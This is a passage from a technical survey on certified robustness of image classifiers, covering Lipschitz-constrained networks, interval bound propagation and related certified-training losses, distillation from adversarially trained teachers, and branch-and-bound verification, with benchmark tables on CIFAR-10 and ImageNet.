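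*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by constructing an explicit orthogonal kernel for an ordinary convolution routine. Training on ImageNet takes at most 13% longer than with unconstrained convolutions. The software library also replaces standard components that would break the guarantee. Batch normalisation, for instance, divides by the measured spread of the values, which can magnify changes, so the library only subtracts the mean. An ordinary skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which can double a change, so the library uses a weighted average. The library's tests also found a published activation function with a constant of √2 instead of 1. Ten layers with that error would make a certificate 32 times too large.

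Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It uses shifts because Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could not relate neighbouring parts of the image. Shifting every channel reduced accuracy to 79.0%.

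### Training for large margins

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can still have small certificates. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained the same network design, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, under two settings of the loss. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, because the margins were too small to certify that radius. The other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy.

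The loss must therefore reward margin as well as correctness. A radius of 36/255, about 0.14, requires a margin of 0.2 when L = 1. One suitable loss is the hinge loss max(0, 0.2 − margin). A smoother version subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy, so that an example counts as correct only when its margin exceeds the offset. The program also divides the scores by a number called the temperature. Higher temperatures favour certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy more.

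A network with a fixed constant cannot give every example a large margin. If two images of different classes are a distance of 0.4 apart, for example, their certified radii cannot add up to more than 0.4. Lai and colleagues argue that training should therefore stop spending effort on examples that already have comfortable margins. Their logit annealing loss is

$$-T(1-p)^{\beta}\ln p$$

where p is the probability of the correct class after applying an offset and temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks the loss for examples that the network already classifies confidently. With β = 1, an example with p = 0.95 counts for only a twentieth of its usual loss.

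On ImageNet, switching an earlier network to this loss raised clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Certified accuracy rose more at 108/255, from 16.9% to 18.7%. LipNeXt uses a different loss, which adjusts the required margin to the closest competing class for each image.

### What a constrained network can represent

Limiting every layer might also prevent a network from computing functions that it needs. The absolute value |x| never magnifies a change in x, yet Anil and colleagues showed that stacks of ReLU layers with spectral norms of at most 1 cannot represent it. The usual construction, relu(x) + relu(−x), needs two layers with a norm of √2 each. Dividing the weights of both layers by √2 meets the limit but gives |x|/2, which halves the certificate. This happens because ReLUs discard negative values and the limit prevents later layers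 from amplifying what remains.

Anil and colleagues proposed GroupSort, an activation function that sorts values within small groups without discarding any. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector they form. For example, a network can compute |x| in three steps, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, GroupSort reorders the pair to (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the final layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2.

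Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired on a bounded region, if the size of a change is measured as the largest change to any value. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) studies the Euclidean case. Brau and colleagues note that proofs of this kind cover only functions with a single output, while a classifier with many classes has many outputs. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) approximates functions with several outputs, using networks that satisfy a uniform Lipschitz bound.

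ReLUs also work if the network has suitable skip connections. One simple layer of this kind computes x − 2relu(x), which equals −|x| and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that networks of such layers can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Prach and Lampert tested whether limited expressive power explains the low certified accuracy of real networks. They trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 passes through the data, without the usual random alterations to the images. It reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did far worse on new images. The network had enough capacity to fit the training data, so the problem was generalisation.

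### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, process a sequence with attention, which replaces each item with a weighted average of all the items. The weights are a softmax of the dot products between items. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that there is no upper limit on how much standard attention can magnify a change in its input.

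In the sequence 0, c, −c, the product of the first number with each of the three is zero, so all three receive equal weight and the first number's output is their average, zero. If the first number increases slightly, the weights shift towards c. In its simplest form, Kim and colleagues' formula for the slope of the output is the variance of the three numbers plus one third, or (2c² + 1)/3. The slope is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100.

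Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are restricted to a fixed range, but the constant depends on that range. Kim and colleagues designed a version that computes its weights from the squared distances between items instead of their products. This version has a finite constant over all inputs, but their bound on it grows slightly faster than the square root of the sequence's length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses other features of transformer design but leaves out attention.

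### Current accuracy

The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for BRONet and LipNeXt. BRONet's generated images number four million, compared with 50,000 real ones.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
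| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

These radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 steps, or every value by about two thirds of a step. Certified accuracy at these radii is therefore not comparable with accuracy under attacks that can change every value by up to 8/255.

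Enlarging a network improves its clean accuracy more than it improves its certified accuracy at large radii. With generated images, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million weights added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but only 0.9 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255. Without generated images, the 256-million-weight network did worse at that radius than the 64-million-weight one, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. An older network with a loss tuned for large radii still has the best certified accuracy at 108/255 without generated images, 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%.

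On ImageNet, the results at a radius of 36/255 are as follows.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | None | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | None | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 57.0% | 41.2% |

The best ordinary ImageNet classifiers reach about 91% clean accuracy, so the guarantee still requires giving up a lot of clean accuracy. BRONet trained with two million generated images comes within half a point of the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt network with 23 times as many weights. LipNeXt's main advantage is that it makes such large networks practical. One pass through ImageNet on eight processors took 8.9 minutes for its billion-weight version and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

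Hu and colleagues also trained separate networks for a radius of 1, about seven times the earlier radius. The two-billion-weight version reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at this radius from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the number of layers from 32 to 128 added less than one percentage point.

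### What more data buys

Prach and Lampert trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using the same total computation for each. Each time the training set doubled, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about five percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less. The gain per doubling has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, and on MNIST accuracy had already leveled off.

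Generated images appear to help less than this. Adding four million of them enlarged BRONet's CIFAR-10 training set about 81-fold, or a little over six doublings, but raised certified accuracy by only 7.7 points, about 1.2 points per doubling. The lower quality of generated images may explain part of the difference, and Prach and Lampert found that networks of a fixed size gain less and less from extra data.

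A simple example suggests why robust classification needs so much data. Each input has 20 coordinates that are either 1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign always matches the label. An arbitrary rule links the 20 large coordinates to the label. An ordinary classifier can predict the label from the sign of the tiny coordinate. But a small perturbation can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule for about a million combinations of the large ones. 10,000 examples cover at most 1% of these combinations, and the classifier can only guess the labels of the rest.

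CIFAR-10 partly shares this property. Prach and Lampert kept only the directions in which the images vary least, which together account for 2% of the total variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained classified 85% of test images correctly, while a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified accuracy of 9%.

### Exact invariance to transformations

A Lipschitz limit still allows the output to change a little when the input does, but for some transformations a designer can prevent any change in the output. These transformations must form a group, which means that performing two in a row is equivalent to performing one in the set, and that the set contains a transformation that undoes each one. For example, the rotations of a square image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group.

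One method is to run any network f on every transformed copy of the input and average the scores:

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T\in G} f(Tx)$$

G is the group, and |G| is the number of transformations in it. Rotating the input by 90 degrees only reorders the four copies, so the average stays the same. This holds for every input without special training, but averaging multiplies the computation for each prediction by |G|.

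Suppose that swapping the small network's two input coordinates should not matter. The score is 1.0 at (1, 0.5) and 1.5 at (0.5, 1), so the averaged network gives 1.25 at both. Swapping coordinates preserves distances, so the averaged network's constant is still at most 2, and its certificate is at least 1.25/2 = 0.625 around each point. The averaged network is therefore unaffected by the swap and also certified against small perturbations.

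The other method is to build the symmetry into the layers. A convolution uses the same kernel at every position, so shifting the image with wrap-around edges shifts the layer's output by the same amount. If the network adds up the output over all positions, the total does not depend on the shift. This avoids running the network on every transformed copy of the input, but the designer has to make every layer preserve the symmetry.

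Many realistic perturbations do not form a group. Rotations of up to 30 degrees are not a group because two of them can add up to 60. Extending the set to all rotations would create a group but would also make a handwritten 6 indistinguishable from a 9. On a pixel grid, rotations by most angles also blur the image slightly, so no other rotation undoes them exactly. Snow and haze hide parts of the scene that no transformation can restore.

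## Can a proven bound serve as the training loss?

Certified training calculates a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, then adjusts the weights to lower that bound. The bound can overestimate the worst-case loss, while adversarial training can underestimate it because its attacks can miss the worst perturbation. If the bound for an image is low enough, it also proves that no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Certified training works on networks with ordinary layers, and most of the research considers perturbations that change each input value by no more than a fixed amount.

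The bound has to be quick to compute, because training needs a new one for every image on every pass. Kohli and colleagues point out that it must also be differentiable with respect to the weights, so that training can use its gradient.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest bound in use is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces the input with a box, which gives each coordinate a range with a centre μ and a radius r. At the start, μ is the image and every radius is ε. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds b produces a new box:

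$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The radius grows this way because each input value might move in whichever direction changes the result most. A relu never falls when its input rises, so the program applies it to the top and bottom of each range. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

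The table shows the boxes for the small network at (1, 0.5).

| Quantity | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| First relu | 1.3 to 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| Second relu | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0 to 1.1 |
| Score | 0.6 to 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.1 |
| True lowest score | 0.8 | 0.4 |

With ε = 0.1, the score cannot fall below 0.6, so the prediction is provably safe. With ε = 0.3, the bound is −0.2, which does not prove the prediction safe. The bound is too low because IBP treats the two relus as independent. The first is lowest when x₁ is 0.7 and the second is highest when x₁ is 1.3, and x₁ cannot have both values at once.

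These errors build up with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most layers in their networks multiplied the radius by 10 to 100. In networks that update a state over a long sequence, the box can grow while the true range shrinks. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which each update shortens the state by 15% but widens the box by 20%.

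IBP is useful for training because its error depends on the weights. A network that computes 2relu(x₂) has the same score as the small network wherever x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0. With ε = 0.3, x₂ ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so IBP gives a lowest score of 0.4, which is the true minimum. Training can therefore favour weights for which the boxes are accurate.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that after training with interval bound propagation (IBP), IBP alone can certify almost as many test images as a far slower verifier. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 91.79% and the slower verifier 91.95%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 31.56% and 32.04% at ε = 8/255, but the gap was wider at ε = 2/255, where they were 44.12% and 50.02%.

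### From the bound to a loss

With several classes, the program computes the cross-entropy loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. Cross-entropy rises when the correct class's score falls or another class's score rises, so this loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss. For the small network with ε = 0.3, the bound of −0.2 on the score gives a loss of 0.80, compared with a true worst-case loss of 0.51.

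Gowal and colleagues tightened the bound by subtracting the class scores before bounding them. Suppose the scores are 5x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − x₂, and each input can move by 0.1. Each score can then move by 0.6, so bounding them separately gives a possible fall of 1.2 in the margin between them. Subtracting first gives a margin of 2x₂, which can fall by only 0.2.

Their full training loss also includes the loss on the original image:

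$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

Training starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually lowers κ to ½. It also gradually raises ε from zero to its target, which Gowal and colleagues found necessary.

The small network suggests why. With ε = 0.3, the bound on the score is negative, so shrinking both output weights to zero lowers the loss from 0.80 to 0.69, but leaves a useless network that gives every input a score of zero. With ε = 0.1, the bound is positive and shrinking the weights raises the loss. Starting with a small ε therefore favours weights that separate the classes, and these weights can adapt as the boxes widen. The problem is much worse in a deep network with random weights, because each layer enlarges the box. In 2021 Shi and colleagues introduced starting weights that keep the early boxes small, which allowed ε to rise faster.

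IBP training is also fast. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, one pass through MNIST with a small network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training and 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven-step PGD.

### Tighter bounds came first

The first methods of this kind used more precise bounds. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter considered the set of all final-layer outputs that allowed perturbations can produce. This set has a complicated shape, so they enclosed it in a larger convex set, where the worst case is easier to bound. If every point in the larger set gives the correct class, so does every allowed perturbation.

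Their method encloses each relu between straight lines. In the small network with ε = 0.3, the second relu receives values z from −0.1 to 1.1. The line (1.1/1.2)(z + 0.1) is never below relu(z) in that range. Substituting the line for the relu gives

$$s(x) \;\ge\; (x_1+x_2)-\tfrac{1.1}{1.2}(x_1-x_2+0.1) \;=\; \tfrac{1}{12}\,(x_1+23x_2-1.1)$$

The right-hand side is lowest at (0.7, 0.2), where it equals 0.35. This is much closer to the true value of 0.4 than IBP's −0.2 is, because the line still depends on x₁ and x₂ and most of the x₁ terms cancel.

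Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, adapted abstract interpretation, a software analysis technique that runs a program on whole sets of inputs, described by simple shapes. Their system, DiffAI, does the same for a neural network and makes the calculation differentiable. It offers several shapes, from boxes to more precise ones that need more computation.

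Gowal and colleagues then showed that training with plain boxes could give higher certified accuracy than training with more precise bounds. The best certified accuracy rose from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Wong and colleagues' method also took two minutes per pass through MNIST, even with a shortcut.

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports, from correspondence with Gowal and colleagues, that IBP reached the CIFAR-10 record only with an added adversarial loss. Without that loss, certified accuracy was 27.09%.

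The same 2019 paper introduced CROWN-IBP. CROWN is another straight-line bound, which chooses the lower line for each relu according to its range. CROWN-IBP uses cheap boxes for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the final scores, then blends the result with the IBP bound. If m is a lower bound on the margin, the blend is

$$m = (1-\beta)\,m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\, m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

with β falling from 1 to 0 during training. Both parts are valid lower bounds, so any blend of them is too. CROWN-IBP had lower clean and certified error rates than the other IBP methods in the paper's experiments. Its schedule typically starts with the tight bound and ends with the loose one.

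### Why tighter bounds often train worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) tested whether tighter bounds, which certify more images on a finished network, are also better for training. It trained networks, each with one of five bounds, and certified each network with the bound used to train it. It measured a bound's tightness by how many images the bound certified on an ordinary network over a range of ε, so higher numbers mean tighter bounds. In the table, DeepZ is equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound, hBox combines boxes with exact formulas for relus that cannot switch, and "CROWN-IBP only" is CROWN-IBP without the blend with IBP. The MNIST results are for ε = 0.3 and the CIFAR-10 results are for ε = 8/255.

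| Bound used in training | Tightness | MNIST certified | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP only | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Training with IBP, the loosest bound, produced the best network in both columns. Looseness itself does not help. Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one bound is always at least as tight as another, the best possible weights for the tighter bound certify at least as many images. hBox is always at least as tight as IBP, but training with it produced worse networks, so gradient descent must have failed to find the best weights for hBox.

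They gave two reasons. The first is that some bounds jump when a weight changes slightly. Take a network that computes relu(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. The output is never below 1, and IBP gives a lower bound of 1 for every w up to 1. For w at or just below zero, CROWN also gives 1, because it uses relu(z) ≥ 0. Once w is above zero, CROWN switches to relu(z) ≥ z, and its lower bound on the output drops to w, which is nearly zero. The gradient just before the jump doesn't reflect this drop, so a training step can land in a much worse region.

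The second reason is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When only the first layer's weights change along a line, the IBP bound is piecewise linear. At every ReLU layer, DeepZ and CROWN divide by quantities that depend on the weights, so their bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow with each layer by a factor of three times the layer's width. Such functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

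| Bound | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | Yes |
| hBox | No | Yes |
| DeepZ | Yes | No |
| CROWN | No | No |
| CROWN-IBP only | No | No |

The match between this table and the certified accuracies is only suggestive, because the five bounds differ in many ways. A more controlled experiment artificially loosened IBP and varied the number of jumps. At one level of looseness, versions with few jumps certified 81.8% of MNIST images on average, while versions with the most jumps certified 57.0%. But when the loosening was very slight, the number of jumps made almost no difference.

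Jovanović and colleagues also modified the tighter bounds to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity. Fixing one property usually harmed another, and none of the modified bounds beat IBP. The full CROWN-IBP method often beats IBP because it combines two bounds during training.

### Small boxes and mixed losses

IBP training gives networks that are easy to certify but inaccurate, because the boxes exaggerate the danger and training responds by suppressing useful features. Müller and colleagues therefore proposed SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), which bounds the loss only near an attack point. A designer chooses a fraction λ, and the small box has radius τ = λε. The program runs PGD to find an attack point, then moves it just far enough towards the original image for the small box to fit inside the perturbation set. The loss is

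$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L_{\text{IBP}}(x',\tau), \qquad x' = \Pi_{\varepsilon-\tau}(x_{\text{adv}})$$

where Π moves the attack point to the nearest point within ε − τ of the image. With λ = 0 this is adversarial training, and with λ = 1 it is IBP.

Shrinking the box has a disproportionate effect, because trained networks have more inactive relus than active ones. If a relu receives a value of −1, a box of radius 0.5 around that value leaves it inactive, with an output of zero, but a box of radius 2 raises its highest output to 1. Müller and colleagues proved that when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, the average radius after a relu layer grows more than proportionally with the radius before it.

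De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, obtained similar results with a simpler formula. Their MTL-IBP loss is a weighted sum of the loss at an attack point and the IBP loss over the whole perturbation set:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,L(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}(x,\varepsilon)$$

A second version, CC-IBP, takes the weighted sum of the margins instead and then computes one loss from the result. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if changing a single parameter moves it continuously from the attack loss to the bound, as is the case for SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP. They argue that this flexibility matters more than the particular formula, and they found that a closer approximation to the worst-case loss did not always produce a better network.

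The next table compares the losses on the small network with ε = 0.3. The attack finds the true worst case at (1, 0.5). At (0.1, 0.2), the attack is the earlier PGD search, which stopped at (−0.1, 0) and missed the worst point.

| Loss | At (1, 0.5) | At (0.1, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| True worst case | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Attack point | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| IBP | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.53 | 0.96 |
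| CROWN | 0.53 | 1.01 |
| IBP averaged with the clean loss | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| SABR, box radius 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The losses computed purely from IBP, Wong and Kolter's bound, CROWN or CROWN-IBP are true upper bounds. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are upper bounds only at the setting where they reduce to IBP. In the second column, SABR and MTL-IBP fall below the true worst case because the attack failed. Averaging IBP with the clean loss, as Gowal and colleagues did, can also give a value below the true worst case. The certificates still hold because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

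CROWN is usually much tighter than IBP, but its result at (0.1, 0.2) is worse. Only a few pairs of bounds have a proof that one is tighter than the other on every network.

### Comparing the methods across the whole trade-off

Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of single networks depends on the settings the researchers chose. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares whole Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the front if no other network is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

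They tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automated search, which used earlier results to choose the next settings. For each method and benchmark, they ran the search three times with 100 trials each. It covered every setting they considered relevant, including the learning rate, the schedule for ε, the weight κ on the clean loss, and the strength of the attack. They scored the trials with fast, incomplete verifiers. They then scored the networks on the resulting fronts with a complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image and testing only one network from each nearly identical group.

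All the main results use the same seven-layer convolutional network. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

- **CIFAR-10 at 2/255:** SABR gave the best clean accuracy while keeping strong certified accuracy. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy, by a small margin.
- **CIFAR-10 at 8/255:** All four methods contributed to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP were best where clean accuracy was high, SABR and MTL-IBP were best where certified accuracy was high, and the differences were modest.
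- **Tiny ImageNet at 1/255:** SABR was again best for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy.

The table compares networks from these fronts with those from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark in which Mao and colleagues tuned the same methods by trying combinations of settings from a fixed grid. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
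|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
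| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

Earlier studies had undertuned several methods, especially the older ones. At 2/255, better tuning raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost nine points and its certified accuracy by almost four. One cause was that later researchers had dropped the gradual shift from the clean loss to the bound, controlled by κ, as unnecessary, but it proved crucial for IBP and CROWN-IBP in the search. Differences of less than half a point mean little, since retraining with another random seed can change the results by that much.

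At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely improved in years. IBP with the 2021 improvements by Shi and colleagues reached 34.97%, and the highest new result, also from IBP, is 35.35%. Clean accuracy has improved more. An IBP network from the new search reached 52.59% clean accuracy with 35.09% certified, compared with 48.94% clean for the 2021 network. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP reached nearly the same results, with certified accuracy of 93% to 94%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that research should concentrate on larger perturbations.

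All the figures in the table probably overestimate performance on new images. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their results on the test images, a common practice in the field that favours settings that happen to suit those images. They measured the effect by repeating the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. Every method's new front was strictly worse than its original at 2/255, and this was almost always so at 8/255. If the final networks also trained on only the remaining four fifths, some of the drop came from having less data. Even so, tuning on test images gives an unfair advantage to whichever method has the most settings to adjust.

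Cutting the verifier's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 fronts unchanged. At 2/255, it reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Tiny ImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. Reducing the number of search trials did more harm, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend devoting computation to tuning and training networks that are quick to verify.

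### Learning from adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones on both clean and attacked images, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Two methods from 2026 use them as teachers for distillation, in which a student network learns both to predict the labels and to imitate a teacher's outputs or internal values.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, adds a distillation term to CC-IBP. The student tries to match the teacher's features, which are the values entering the last layer. The loss of this method, CC-Dist, is

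$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}} = L_{\text{CC}} + \beta\sum_i \max\big\{(\underline{h}_i-t_i)^2,\;(\overline{h}_i-t_i)^2\big\}$$

Here tᵢ is the teacher's feature i on the original image. The range from h̲ᵢ to h̄ᵢ combines the student's feature on the attacked image with its IBP range, using the same weight α as CC-IBP. The student's features therefore have to stay close to the teacher's clean features even when the student's input changes.

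The table gives averages over six training runs, with clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. ImageNet64 is ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Benchmark | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% |

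Distillation improved clean and certified accuracy on every benchmark, although at 8/255 the gain in certified accuracy was within the variation between runs. Students had much higher certified accuracy than their teachers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one teacher had 88.23% clean accuracy, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Its student had 81.55% clean accuracy, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500 images. Distilling from a teacher with ordinary training gave worse results, so the teacher's robustness matters.

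Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keep the teacher out of the bound. Their method, AD-CERT, is MTL-IBP with a different attack term:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}(x,\varepsilon)$$

The student's class probabilities on the attacked image have to match the teacher's on the original, which gives each margin between class scores a finite target. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to two classes, the student's scores for them should differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. With ordinary labels, a larger margin always lowers the attack loss, so the loss sets no limit on the margin.

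AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255, and 40.06% and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet. Its certified accuracies are about 0.3 to 0.5 points above those Melis and colleagues cite for CC-Dist, but its clean accuracies are lower. At 8/255, both methods have much lower certified accuracy than SortNet, a network built from layers that cannot magnify the largest change to any value. SortNet reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy there, but it does much worse than either method on the other two benchmarks.

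Melis and colleagues also ran AD-CERT and CC-Dist with the same teacher and settings, and AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy at 2/255 grew to 5.4 points. But they had chosen those settings for AD-CERT. CC-Dist certified 59.80% in that comparison and over 64% in De Palma's own experiments, so the settings and the teacher probably account for most of the gap.

Better tuning may improve results as much as distillation does. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, MTL-IBP reached 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet without a teacher. Its certified accuracy was 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's, at almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one of their SABR networks reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, close to CC-Dist. These comparisons are rough, because the studies used different verification procedures and Kaulen and colleagues selected the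 best of 300 trials on the test images. In De Palma's repeated runs, a teacher helped when the other settings stayed fixed, but nobody has tested whether it still helps after an equally thorough search.

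## Can robust training be combined with checks made afterwards?

Yes, and some training methods depend on such checks. SABR and MTL-IBP, for example, train on losses that are not true bounds on the worst-case loss, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness afterwards. A designer can also train a network on noisy images and certify its predictions by a vote over noisy copies of each input, retrain a network on the failures that a verifier finds, or test the finished network with attacks that were not used in training.

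### Verifying with branch and bound

Branch and bound automates the argument by cases that settled the small network's worst score. It is the core of α,β-CROWN, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank first among 13 tools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, set out the procedure:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set, using straight lines in place of every relu that might switch. If the bound is positive, the input is safe.
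2. Otherwise, pick one of those relus and split the set into the inputs that make it active and the inputs that make it inactive.
3. Compute a new bound for each part. The chosen relu is now exactly linear, so the bound is usually tighter.
4. Discard every part with a positive bound and split the others again.

If no parts remain, the input is safe. Once every ReLU in a part has a fixed state, the bound is exact, so with enough time the procedure can always determine whether an input is safe.

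The small network needs one split at (1, 0.5) if each coordinate can move by 0.45. The second relu then receives values from −0.4 to 1.4, and a straight line in its place gives a lowest score of −0.1, which proves nothing. After the split, the two parts are easy:

- Where the relu is active, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.1.
- Where it is inactive, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

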